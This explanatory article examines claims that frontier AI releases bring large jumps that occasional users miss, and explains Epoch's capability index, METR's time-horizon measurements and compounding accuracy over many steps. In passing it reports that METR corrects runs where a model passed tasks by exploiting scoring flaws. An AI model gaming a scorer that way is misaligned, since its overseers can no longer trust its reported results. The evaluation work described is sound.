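# How large the jumps between AI model releases are, and why occasional users may underestimate them

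## The claim that occasional users miss the jumps

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write prose and produce code. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each release a new model every few months. The most capable models available at any time are called frontier models, and because releases are so frequent, a model seldom stays at the frontier for long. Since early 2026, several people who work with these models every day have argued that recent releases brought sudden, large improvements and that most of the public has not noticed. Here, an occasional user is someone who uses AI on some days but not daily, and a frequent user is someone who uses it daily or nearly so.

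Occasional and heavy users often use different models, because the model a person gets depends on their level of access. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* described a hierarchy of free users, paying users, power users, people with early previews, and a small group of insiders testing models that nobody else can try. OpenAI counts more than 50 million paying subscribers among ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users, so roughly 6 per cent pay.

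They may also use the models in different ways. In an ordinary chat, the user asks a question and the model answers it. An agent is a model that works through many steps with little human input. The user states a goal, the model writes a command, and the surrounding software (the scaffold) runs it on a computer and feeds the result back. The model then generates the next step, and the process repeats until the model signals that the job is finished. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are agents built mainly for programming.

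To compare models, companies and outside testers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

### Major releases, late 2025 to December 2026

The list covers OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models figure most in the argument.

- November 2025: Claude Opus 4.5
- December 2025: GPT-5.2
- February 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex (5 February), a model for programming, and Claude Opus 4.6
- 5 March 2026: GPT-5.4, for paying users only; a smaller version, GPT-5.4 mini, reached free users on 17 March
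- 7 April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview, for selected organisations only, because of its ability to find security flaws in software
- 23 April 2026: GPT-5.5
- 28 May 2026: Claude Opus 4.8
- June 2026: Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with restricted access
- Mid-2026: GPT-5.6 Sol, at first a preview for OpenAI's partners, and Claude Opus 5
- 3 September 2026: GPT-6 Astra
- 9 November 2026: Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2
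- 17 November 2026: GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol

Someone who tried ChatGPT in November 2025 and came back a year later would have missed seven numbered versions (OpenAI also released a GPT-6.1 in the autumn). The names don't help much in keeping track. Claude Opus 5 came from a line that had ranked below Fable, but it was cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

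Not everyone gets a new model on its release date, either. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that GPT-6.2 went to subscribers on the Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, and organisations have to apply for Mythos, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

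### Shumer's essay and Karpathy's post

The most widely read statement of the claim came from Matt Shumer, who runs a company that sells AI writing software. He posted a long essay on X in February 2026, and Fortune printed a shortened version on 11 February. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) wrote that he was no longer needed for the technical part of his job. He would describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours, and come back to finished software that the AI had opened, clicked through and corrected by itself. A couple of months earlier, he had still been guiding the AI and making edits. In the longer version, he named GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 as the turning point, according to Buteau's *Lessons from Matt Shumer*. GPT-5.3-Codex had been released six days before the Fortune version appeared.

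Shumer gave several reasons why other people had missed this. Many tried ChatGPT in 2023 or early 2024 and found it unreliable, and he agreed that it was. Most use the free version, which he said was "over a year behind" the paid one. Even paying users often keep the default model, which may be faster but weaker, and ask it quick questions as if it were a search engine. He advised paying for a subscription, picking the strongest model in the menu, and giving it real work, such as a whole contract, a messy spreadsheet, or a client's tax return.

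One passage in Shumer's essay makes the claim harder to test. Shumer wrote that anyone who still thinks AI progress is hitting a wall has not used the current models, has an incentive to play them down, or is going by an experience from 2024. This omits the possibility that someone gave the current models a fair trial and found little difference. An empirical test would have to allow for such people and count them.

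Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's Autopilot team, gave a more careful version of the claim on X in April 2026. He was responding to a remark that people who use AI more to write code are more awed by it. Karpathy thought there was a growing gap in understanding and gave two reasons.

One is that people judge by old or free models. His example was viral videos in which ChatGPT's voice mode mishandled the question of whether to drive or walk to a car wash. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) added that the voice mode, when asked for its knowledge cutoff, answered April 2024. That date fits a model about two years behind the frontier, which few users would guess.

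The other reason is that the gains are largest in technical work, so even someone paying $200 a month would see less of them when searching, writing or asking for advice. Karpathy's explanation was that training works best where a computer can check the answer, such as whether code passes its tests, and that business customers pay most for technical skills. In his account, the people most impressed both pay for the best agents and use them professionally for programming, mathematics or research.

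Shumer and Karpathy are usually read as making the same point, but they disagree about which users should notice the jumps, and this matters for testing the claim. Shumer wrote that AI "gets better at everything simultaneously", which implies that an accountant who buys the best model and gives it serious work should be about as impressed as a programmer. Karpathy's view implies that the accountant should notice much less improvement, at least for now.

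In Karpathy's version, both camps can also be right about what they have seen. The voice mode does fail at easy questions, and in the same month the best coding agent could spend an hour reorganising a large codebase without losing track of the task. An occasional user may be right that AI has hardly changed for the things they do with it, but it is a mistake to conclude that AI has hardly changed in general. A programmer can also overgeneralise, by assuming that AI has already improved as much at legal work as it has at coding.

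By the middle of the year, the idea had become common in news coverage. Axios described AI as a revolution for power users but something closer to a smarter search bar for the average person.

### The first replies

Shumer's essay drew heavy criticism within a day. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* collected reactions from journalists and commentators. Several called the essay a disguised advertisement, while others took it as a fair warning. Harry Khachatrian, a film critic and software engineer, said that AI helped in certain areas but could do none of what Shumer described. His reply counts slightly against the claim, since software engineers should have seen the change first. However, he did not say which models he had used.

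The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, called Shumer's essay "weaponized hype". His main complaint was about reliability. Shumer gave no data on how often the new systems build a complex app without errors. He cited measurements by the research group METR of how long a task AI systems can complete, but left out that these are for coding tasks and require success only half the time. Marcus still agreed that something had changed recently and that users could now let the newest systems run more on their own. He quoted a friend, a skilled programmer, who had the same experience as Shumer, except that the right answer came out only "sometimes". The friend thought this made the systems more dangerous, because people check less carefully as the output gets closer to looking right.

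In *The AI panic ignores something important*, Parmy Olson (2026) called the essay, which by then had been viewed more than 80 million times, "more testimony than evidence". She pointed to national productivity statistics that were up slightly but generally within their historic range, a labour market without visible disruption, and a randomised trial by METR, in which experienced developers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI tools. The trial dates from 2025, so it does not measure what the models of February 2026 could do. It is still relevant to how far developers' own reports can be trusted because, as Marcus noted, some programmers believe they have saved time when they have lost it.

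Fortune published a rebuttal nine days after it printed the essay. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing*, accepted that AI can complete long, complex tasks at record speed but rejected nearly every conclusion Shumer drew from this. They objected to his comparison with the early weeks of Covid and to his tone, which they thought would frighten the public and push legislators into restrictions. Their agreement about capability carries less weight than it would from a sceptic. Chilson heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, where Frazier is a senior fellow, and the piece ends with a list of measures to get more people using AI.

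Much of this argument was about jobs, which is a separate matter. In one essay, Shumer reported that the models had leapt ahead, complained that the public had not noticed, and forecast what would happen to office work. Olson's statistics concern the forecast, and Marcus's objections mostly concern the report. None of these critics offered evidence on the complaint, that is, on what occasional users believe about AI and how far off they are.

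### Who is making the claim

Olson observed that the people who spread the most viral claims about AI are likely to benefit most from them. Shumer is co-founder and chief executive of OthersideAI, which makes the writing assistant HyperWrite, and he says he also invests in AI. He invited readers to follow him for his assessments of each major release. Marcus recalled that the advertised results of one of Shumer's earlier models did not replicate.

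Karpathy, by contrast, was not working for a large AI lab when he wrote his post, though he had founded a startup for AI and education, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Founding Member Andrej Karpathy Takes Role at Anthropic* (2026). On 19 May he announced that he was joining Anthropic, where he would help launch a team that uses Claude to speed up research on training, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026).

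These interests are a reason to want better evidence than testimony, but they do not make the testimony false. Karpathy in particular is hard to dismiss as a habitual enthusiast. In October 2025 he told an interviewer that agents were far from reliable and that the models "still need a lot of work" (Fortune, 2025). Five months later, according to *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026), he had not written any code himself for months and described himself as in a "state of psychosis" over what had become possible. Still, he is one person, and he works in the field where he says the change was greatest.

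### Measured steps, perceived jumps and what would test the claim

A measured step is the difference in score between two consecutive releases on a stated test. A perceived jump is a user's impression that a new release is much better than the one before. People who argue about AI progress often confuse the two, but they can differ.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional jobs, at less than a third of the cost. Early testers' impressions were much more mixed. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reported complaints that the new models got stuck in unproductive loops, gave up on assignments too soon and wrote summaries that were hard to follow. In one case, days of attempted improvements left a coding project working worse than before. Other testers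 praised Astra for spotting problems that other models had missed. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied that the company had made substantial changes in the last three or four days before launch, which he believed some reviewers had missed. If he is right, some of the complaints concern a version that was never released to the public. People who get early access are presumably frequent users, so a number of frequent users did not experience this measured improvement as a jump.

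How much improvement a person can notice also depends on what they ask for. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's statement at release that Fable 5's lead over the company's other models grew as tasks became longer and more complex. Anthropic was describing its own product, but if the description is accurate, someone who asks only short questions is using the new model where its advantage is smallest.

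With that distinction in place, the claim comes apart into four statements, any of which could be true while another is false.

1. Releases differ by large steps. This needs old and new models tested on the same tasks under the same conditions. A long series of small, even gains would count against it.
2. Frequent users see the steps. Their impressions would have to agree with the test results, preferably in blind comparisons, where the judge does not know which model produced which answer. Daily use gives a person more chances to notice an improvement, and also more reasons to expect one.
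3. Occasional users do not see the steps. Evidence for this has to set what people believe the models can do beside what the models actually do. Distrust or lack of interest is not enough, because a person can judge a technology accurately and dislike it. Axios cited a Pew Research finding that 63 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, which is an odd thing for a public blind to progress to think, though people can pick up that view from the news without having seen any improvement themselves.
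4. The cause is access, tasks or beliefs. Here the possible explanations predict different results. If access is the cause, an occasional user who receives a frontier model should notice the difference without changing anything else. If the tasks are the cause, the better model will make little impression until the person brings it longer or more technical work. If old beliefs are the cause, neither will help much, because someone who decided in 2023 that AI makes things up has no reason to try it on anything that matters.

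All three explanations fit a person who has a free account, usually asks short questions and does not remember the models of 2023 well, so a survey that finds such people unimpressed cannot show which explanation is the right one.

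## How the size of a step between releases is measured

Subtracting one benchmark score from another is a poor way to compare two releases. A rise from 45 to 55 per cent and a rise from 89 to 99 per cent are both ten points, but the second cuts the error rate from 11 per cent to 1 per cent and leaves the benchmark almost no room to register further improvement. Researchers get around this in two ways. A capability index combines many benchmarks into a single score, so that hard tests can still separate models that score near the top of easy ones. A time horizon describes the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled human needs to do them. Both are statistical estimates based on the same S-shaped curve.

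### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index uses item response theory, a statistical method that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. If one student gets 80 per cent on an easy exam and another gets 60 per cent on a hard one, you can't tell who is better without knowing how much harder the second exam was, and the only evidence for that is how students did on it. Item response theory therefore estimates ability and difficulty together, using students who sat both exams to link them, and finds the values that best account for all the marks. The ECI does the same with AI models in place of students and benchmarks in place of exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out this approach.

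The central formula, in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (which Epoch publishes as its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. Extra capability raises the score quickly around that point and slowly near 0 and 100 per cent.

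Epoch fits every C, D and α at once with a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each. It publishes the average and a 90 per cent interval. The fit uses only benchmark scores, not release dates, so a steady rise over time would be a result of the fit rather than an assumption. To get a score, a model needs at least four benchmark results between 10 and 90 per cent.

Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. To raise its score from 20 to 80 per cent, a model needs to gain about 13 index points on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, and about 35 on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08.

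A release can look larger or smaller depending on which test someone follows. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-5.6 Sol an ECI of 162 and GPT-6 Astra 166. With those numbers in the formula, the expected score on WeirdML rises from 79 to 84 per cent, but on ARC-AGI it rises only from 97 to 99. Both models are far above ARC-AGI's difficulty, and the test would have separated them sharply if they had been near it. According to *A benchmark is a sensor*, questions of similar difficulty make a benchmark very sensitive within a narrow range, while questions of mixed difficulty cover a wider range but give noisier results, because there are few of them at each level.

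Epoch AI sets the size of an index point by convention. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. The scale has no maximum. Epoch treats it as linear, so a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, but warns that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

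The index also has the weaknesses of its benchmarks. Developers can train models with particular tests in mind, and they choose which results to publish. Epoch counters the selective reporting by running its own evaluations and collecting results from independent leaderboards. It leaves out leaderboards that rank models by users' votes, because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. Each new result changes the joint fit slightly, so a model's ECI can change even if nobody tests that model again.

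### Steps on the index

Epoch AI lists the reasoning models that set new records from September 2024 onwards. Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer. Since they appeared, the frontier has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The last column below shows the gain that a steady 14 points a year would have produced since the previous record.

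| Model | Release | ECI (90% interval) | Gain | Gain on trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 (133.0–138.0) | – | – |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 (142.6–147.3) | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) | 2.4 | 0.6 |

The steps along this straight trend are uneven. o1 gained much more than the trend implies and Gemini 2.5 Pro only half as much, and o3 set another record 16 days later. Some of this unevenness may be noise, since the steps are two to six points and the uncertainty intervals are about three to five points wide.

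However, two models can differ in capability even if their intervals overlap. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, pointed out that Epoch's Bayesian version allows direct comparisons between models. Each random draw from the fit contains a capability value for every model, so one can count how often one model's value is higher than another's.

The later records continue the trend. The index rose 13 points in the eleven months from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 16 points in the thirteen months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which is just under 15 points a year in both cases. The exact rate depends on the endpoints, and o1-mini's interval alone is five points wide, but on this scale progress in the year to September 2026 was not unusually fast. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*, Hong (2026) reported that these two models had since taken the top two places.

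A record-setting model can also have only a small lead. GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, which is about seven weeks of progress at the trend rate. Leads also no longer last long. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026), GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months.

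The order of two models can also reverse from one field to another. On software engineering benchmarks, Lee gives Fable 5.1 a score of 167 and Astra 164, while Astra's 170 in mathematics is a record. Epoch puts these scores on the same scale as the general index, so Astra does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a model with a general ECI of 170 would be expected to do. A programmer who switched from Fable 5.1 to Astra in September would have moved to a model that scores slightly lower on the measure closest to their work. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single capability with four separate ones, partly because a single ranking of difficulty cannot represent benchmarks that are trivial for humans but hard for AI models.

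### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is in minutes and hours, which are easier to picture than index points. METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, ranging from looking up a fact to work that takes a human more than a day. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

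METR then pays people to do the tasks as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. Each task typically gets about four attempts, and its length is the geometric mean of the successful ones, which a single very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary mean. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that METR has no usable timing for 29 per cent of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead. The people timed are new to each task, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer. Someone who already knew the project might finish faster.

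Next, METR connects the AI model to a scaffold and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct the results. Finally, METR fits a curve for the chance of success:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

In this formula, t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon and b is the slope. If the task is as long as the horizon, the model's chance of success is 50 per cent. The curve has the same form as Epoch's, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty. The main difference is that Epoch estimates difficulty from AI models' scores, while METR bases it on how long the tasks take humans.

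*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR first measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 per cent success and 25 minutes for 80 per cent. These figures imply a slope of about 0.56. The formula therefore gives GPT-5 a 24 per cent chance of success on a task of roughly nine hours, four times the 50 per cent horizon. Each doubling of the task's length cuts the odds of success by a little over 40 per cent.

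A time horizon measures task length by how long humans take, not how long an AI can work on its own. AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need far less than two hours. Success rates also vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't imply a 50 per cent chance of success on each two-hour task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models. In 83 per cent of cases, repeated runs of one model on one task all ended the same way, compared with about 60 per cent if the runs had been independent.

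### Time horizons since GPT-5

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. These are its figures in minutes, with 95 per cent confidence intervals and o3 as the starting point.

| Model | Release | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 (81–411) | – |
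| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Whether a step is on trend depends on the starting date chosen for the trend. METR found that time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, or about every seven months. From 2023, the doubling time on the larger suite was 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161. From 2024, it was 89 days. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which gives four months, can therefore both be right.

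Epoch's rough conversion gives nearly the same rate as METR's figure from 2023. At 5 points per doubling, 14 index points a year make a doubling every 130 days. The match is unsurprising, because Epoch presumably arrived at the 5 points by comparing the two trends.

The step from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 was ordinary. The horizon grew by a factor of 1.5 in three and a half months, which matches the trend since 2019 but is below the factor of 1.8 that the trend since 2023 predicts.

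Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was well above the trend. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months* puts it at about 12 hours, more than twice that of Opus 4.5, which was released about ten weeks earlier. Even a doubling every 89 days would have produced a factor of only 1.8 over that period. The comparison is rough because METR corrected an error in its curve fitting in March 2026, between the two estimates, and because the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval is also about 12 hours. Still, the jump surprised a METR researcher, who wrote about it in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The pace from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. By early February, Opus 4.6 had already made more than half of the doublings needed to reach that level.

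Later models exceeded the range that METR's tasks could measure reliably. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Mythos Preview was the last model on that version of the chart, and METR listed GPT-5.5 among recent models for which it had no time horizon.

On 20 November METR published results from a new suite of much longer, more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reported that some were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker on tasks requiring judgment than on coding.

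### Why the same step has different sizes

The measured size of the step from o3 to GPT-5 depends on which tasks are used and what success rate is required. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 47 per cent longer than o3's, and on the enlarged suite it was 77 per cent longer. In the first measurements that tdo compared, GPT-5's horizon was 49 per cent longer at 50 per cent success but only 25 per cent longer at 80 per cent. Someone who needed dependable results could reasonably have found GPT-5 a smaller improvement than the headline number.

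The newest models are the hardest to measure because there are too few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the original suite had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered for the leading models, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a horizon considerably. Most of those tasks were also of kinds that AI companies train for anyway. The enlarged suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but humans have completed timed runs on only five of them, and METR uses estimates for the rest. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the enlarged suite was already nearly saturated. When a model passes most of the long tasks, few failures remain to show where its chance of success drops to half, and a small change in the results can move the horizon by hours.

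The intervals are wide partly because a model's horizon might change with an entirely new set of tasks. But when METR compares two models, both have done largely the same tasks. Tasks that overstate one model's horizon will probably overstate the other's, so the ratio between the two horizons is more certain than the separate intervals suggest.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found a similar contrast when testing the human completion times. METR treats these times as exact, although they often come from a few attempts or from an estimate. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 per cent. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The "12 hours" for Opus 4.6 is therefore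 much less certain than the finding that horizons are growing quickly. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, the long tasks would be harder than their completion times imply, and progress would be faster than it appears.

Equal multiples of time may not be equal steps in ability. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and fitted a flexible curve relating human time to AI difficulty, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They required only that longer tasks never become easier. When tested on groups of tasks left out of the fit, the flexible curve did better than the straight line implied by METR's assumption on all twelve measures they used.

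The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that a task that takes a person 20 minutes was hardly more difficult for the AI models than one that takes 3. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

This mostly affects older models. The horizons that change most are between 2 and 15 minutes, from the period of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the flexible curve and the straight line nearly coincide, so the measured steps since GPT-5 barely change. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, their results were almost identical to METR's horizons, so METR's chart seems to space the models correctly by ability, even where the minutes are wrong. However, Nguyen and Fithian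 warned that the curve could have another flat stretch, or a steep one, for tasks longer than those in the old suite. METR's new suite extends into that range.

Some forecasters calculate a time horizon from the ECI for models that METR has not measured, and this conversion adds more uncertainty. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such estimates with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is expected because METR's tasks, unlike most paid work, have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam's comparison of growth casts more doubt on the estimates. He found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted, which suggests that some steps on the benchmarks are smaller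 in practice.

### METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration

Epoch's straight line doesn't show whether progress has sped up at a particular company. METR investigated this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal data and staff. It used Anthropic's own version of the index, the AECI, which includes unreleased models. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). At that rate, gains that used to take two years would take about one.

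Other reasonable ways of doing the calculation gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and the low end means hardly any acceleration. METR used more than the index to reach its broader judgment that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research might explain about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. Faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the speed-up.

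Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation.

The public data can also be read as showing a single large step at Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted that someone looking only at public models could argue for a jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thought the internal models ruled this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and proposed a substantial jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. This matched the points quite well, though it was a quick exercise with trend lines and not a formal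 test.

METR's estimate and Epoch's straight line can both be right. Epoch's line follows whichever company is ahead, while METR studied only Anthropic. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's comparatively slow progress in earlier years could have inflated the ratio. A company that is catching up can accelerate while the overall frontier keeps its pace. Unreleased models also account for some of the difference. According to Mowshowitz, including the recent ones raised METR's estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Members of the public could not have noticed that part of the acceleration, however often they use AI.

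## How steady progress can look like a sudden jump

A model that improves steadily can seem to improve suddenly to one user and not at all to another, because the effect of each improvement depends on how long the user's tasks are. While a task is far too long for the model, improvement barely raises its chance of success. That chance rises quickly as the model's time horizon approaches the length of the task, then levels off once the task is easy.

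### One improvement on tasks of different lengths

Suppose a model's horizon grows from one hour to four hours, and the slope b in METR's formula is 1. On a task that takes a person four hours, the old model's horizon is two doublings too short, so its chance of success is 1 / (1 + e²), or 12 per cent. The new model's horizon equals the length of the task, so its chance is 50 per cent. On a five-minute task, the chance rises only from 97 to 99.6 per cent.

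| Length of task | Success with a 1-hour horizon | Success with a 4-hour horizon | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 97% | 99.6% | 2 |
| 30 minutes | 73% | 95% | 22 |
| 1 hour | 50% | 88% | 38 |
| 2 hours | 27% | 73% | 46 |
| 4 hours | 12% | 50% | 38 |
| 16 hours | 2% | 12% | 10 |

The odds of success grow by a factor of about 7.4 in every row. Someone who gives the model five 5-minute tasks a week would see about seven failures a year with the old model and one with the new. That is a large gain in reliability, but the person experiences it only as six fewer failures over a year. Someone with one four-hour task a week would go from one success every two months to one every two weeks. A frequent user can also miss the improvement if their projects are so long that both models usually fail.

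To tell the two models apart reliably by counting successes, a person would need to try about 22 four-hour tasks with each model, but more than 400 five-minute tasks. (This assumes a standard statistical test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.)

With long tasks, people also have to decide whether to use the model at all. If describing a four-hour task and checking the result takes an hour, and a failed attempt is worthless, delegating the task saves time only if the model succeeds more than a quarter of the time. With a slope of 1, the model reaches that success rate when its horizon is just under two hours. It then makes sense for the user to switch from never delegating the task to always delegating it, although the model has improved only gradually. Shumer says he could suddenly leave his computer for four hours, when a couple of months earlier he had still been guiding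 the AI. His story fits this pattern, but it fits a real leap in ability equally well.

The jump should also look larger to someone who uses AI rarely, provided that they return with a task on which it shows. If horizons double every 131 days, as METR found for the period since 2023, two doublings span almost nine months and probably several releases. A frequent user who kept retrying the four-hour task would see success rise from 12 to 27 to 50 per cent. Someone who tried it once and came back nine months later would see it go straight from 12 to 50 per cent.

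### Fifty steps in a row

Small gains in accuracy also compound when a task has many steps that depend on each other. If a model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and any mistake ruins the result, it completes a 50-step task about 8 per cent of the time (0.95⁵⁰). At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds about 61 per cent of the time. Someone who only asks for one step at a time would see errors fall from one in 20 to one in 100.

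Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this around to ask how many steps a model can complete. If p is the chance of getting a step right, the number of steps that the model completes with probability s is:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If each step succeeds or fails independently, a model has an even chance of completing a task of about 14 steps at 95 per cent accuracy per step, 69 at 99 per cent and 693 at 99.9 per cent. The improvement from 99 to 99.9 per cent is less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, so progress can appear to be slowing on such a test while the length of feasible tasks grows tenfold.

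Their experiment used a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers gave each model a list of common words, each paired with a number. In every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, yet even the best of them fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns. The larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but a person who tried only a single addition could not have told most of the models apart.

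The researchers also measured how many steps reasoning models could execute in a single reply. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100, while the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4, managed 432.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that models never correct themselves, and neither is quite true. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the task went on. When they inserted mistakes into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later, although reasoning models did not. But agents can catch some of their own errors, for example by running the code they have written. If an agent caught half of its errors in the 50-step example, the same improvement would raise its success rate from 28 to 78 per cent, which is almost as large a gain as without any correction.

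The chain and the logistic curve give similar results. If a chain succeeds half the time, one twice as long succeeds a quarter of the time. With a slope of 1, the success rate on the logistic curve falls from 50 to 27 per cent when the task doubles in length. The slope in the first example therefore describes work in which nearly every uncorrected mistake makes the whole task fail.

### The earlier dispute over emergent abilities

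Researchers argued about sudden jumps well before the current releases. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, such as multi-step reasoning, that smaller models lacked and that appeared abruptly once models passed a certain size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring had produced many of these jumps, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) and *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) both recount. Many tests gave credit only for an exactly right answer, and most of the performance curves became smooth under measures that gave credit for partial progress.

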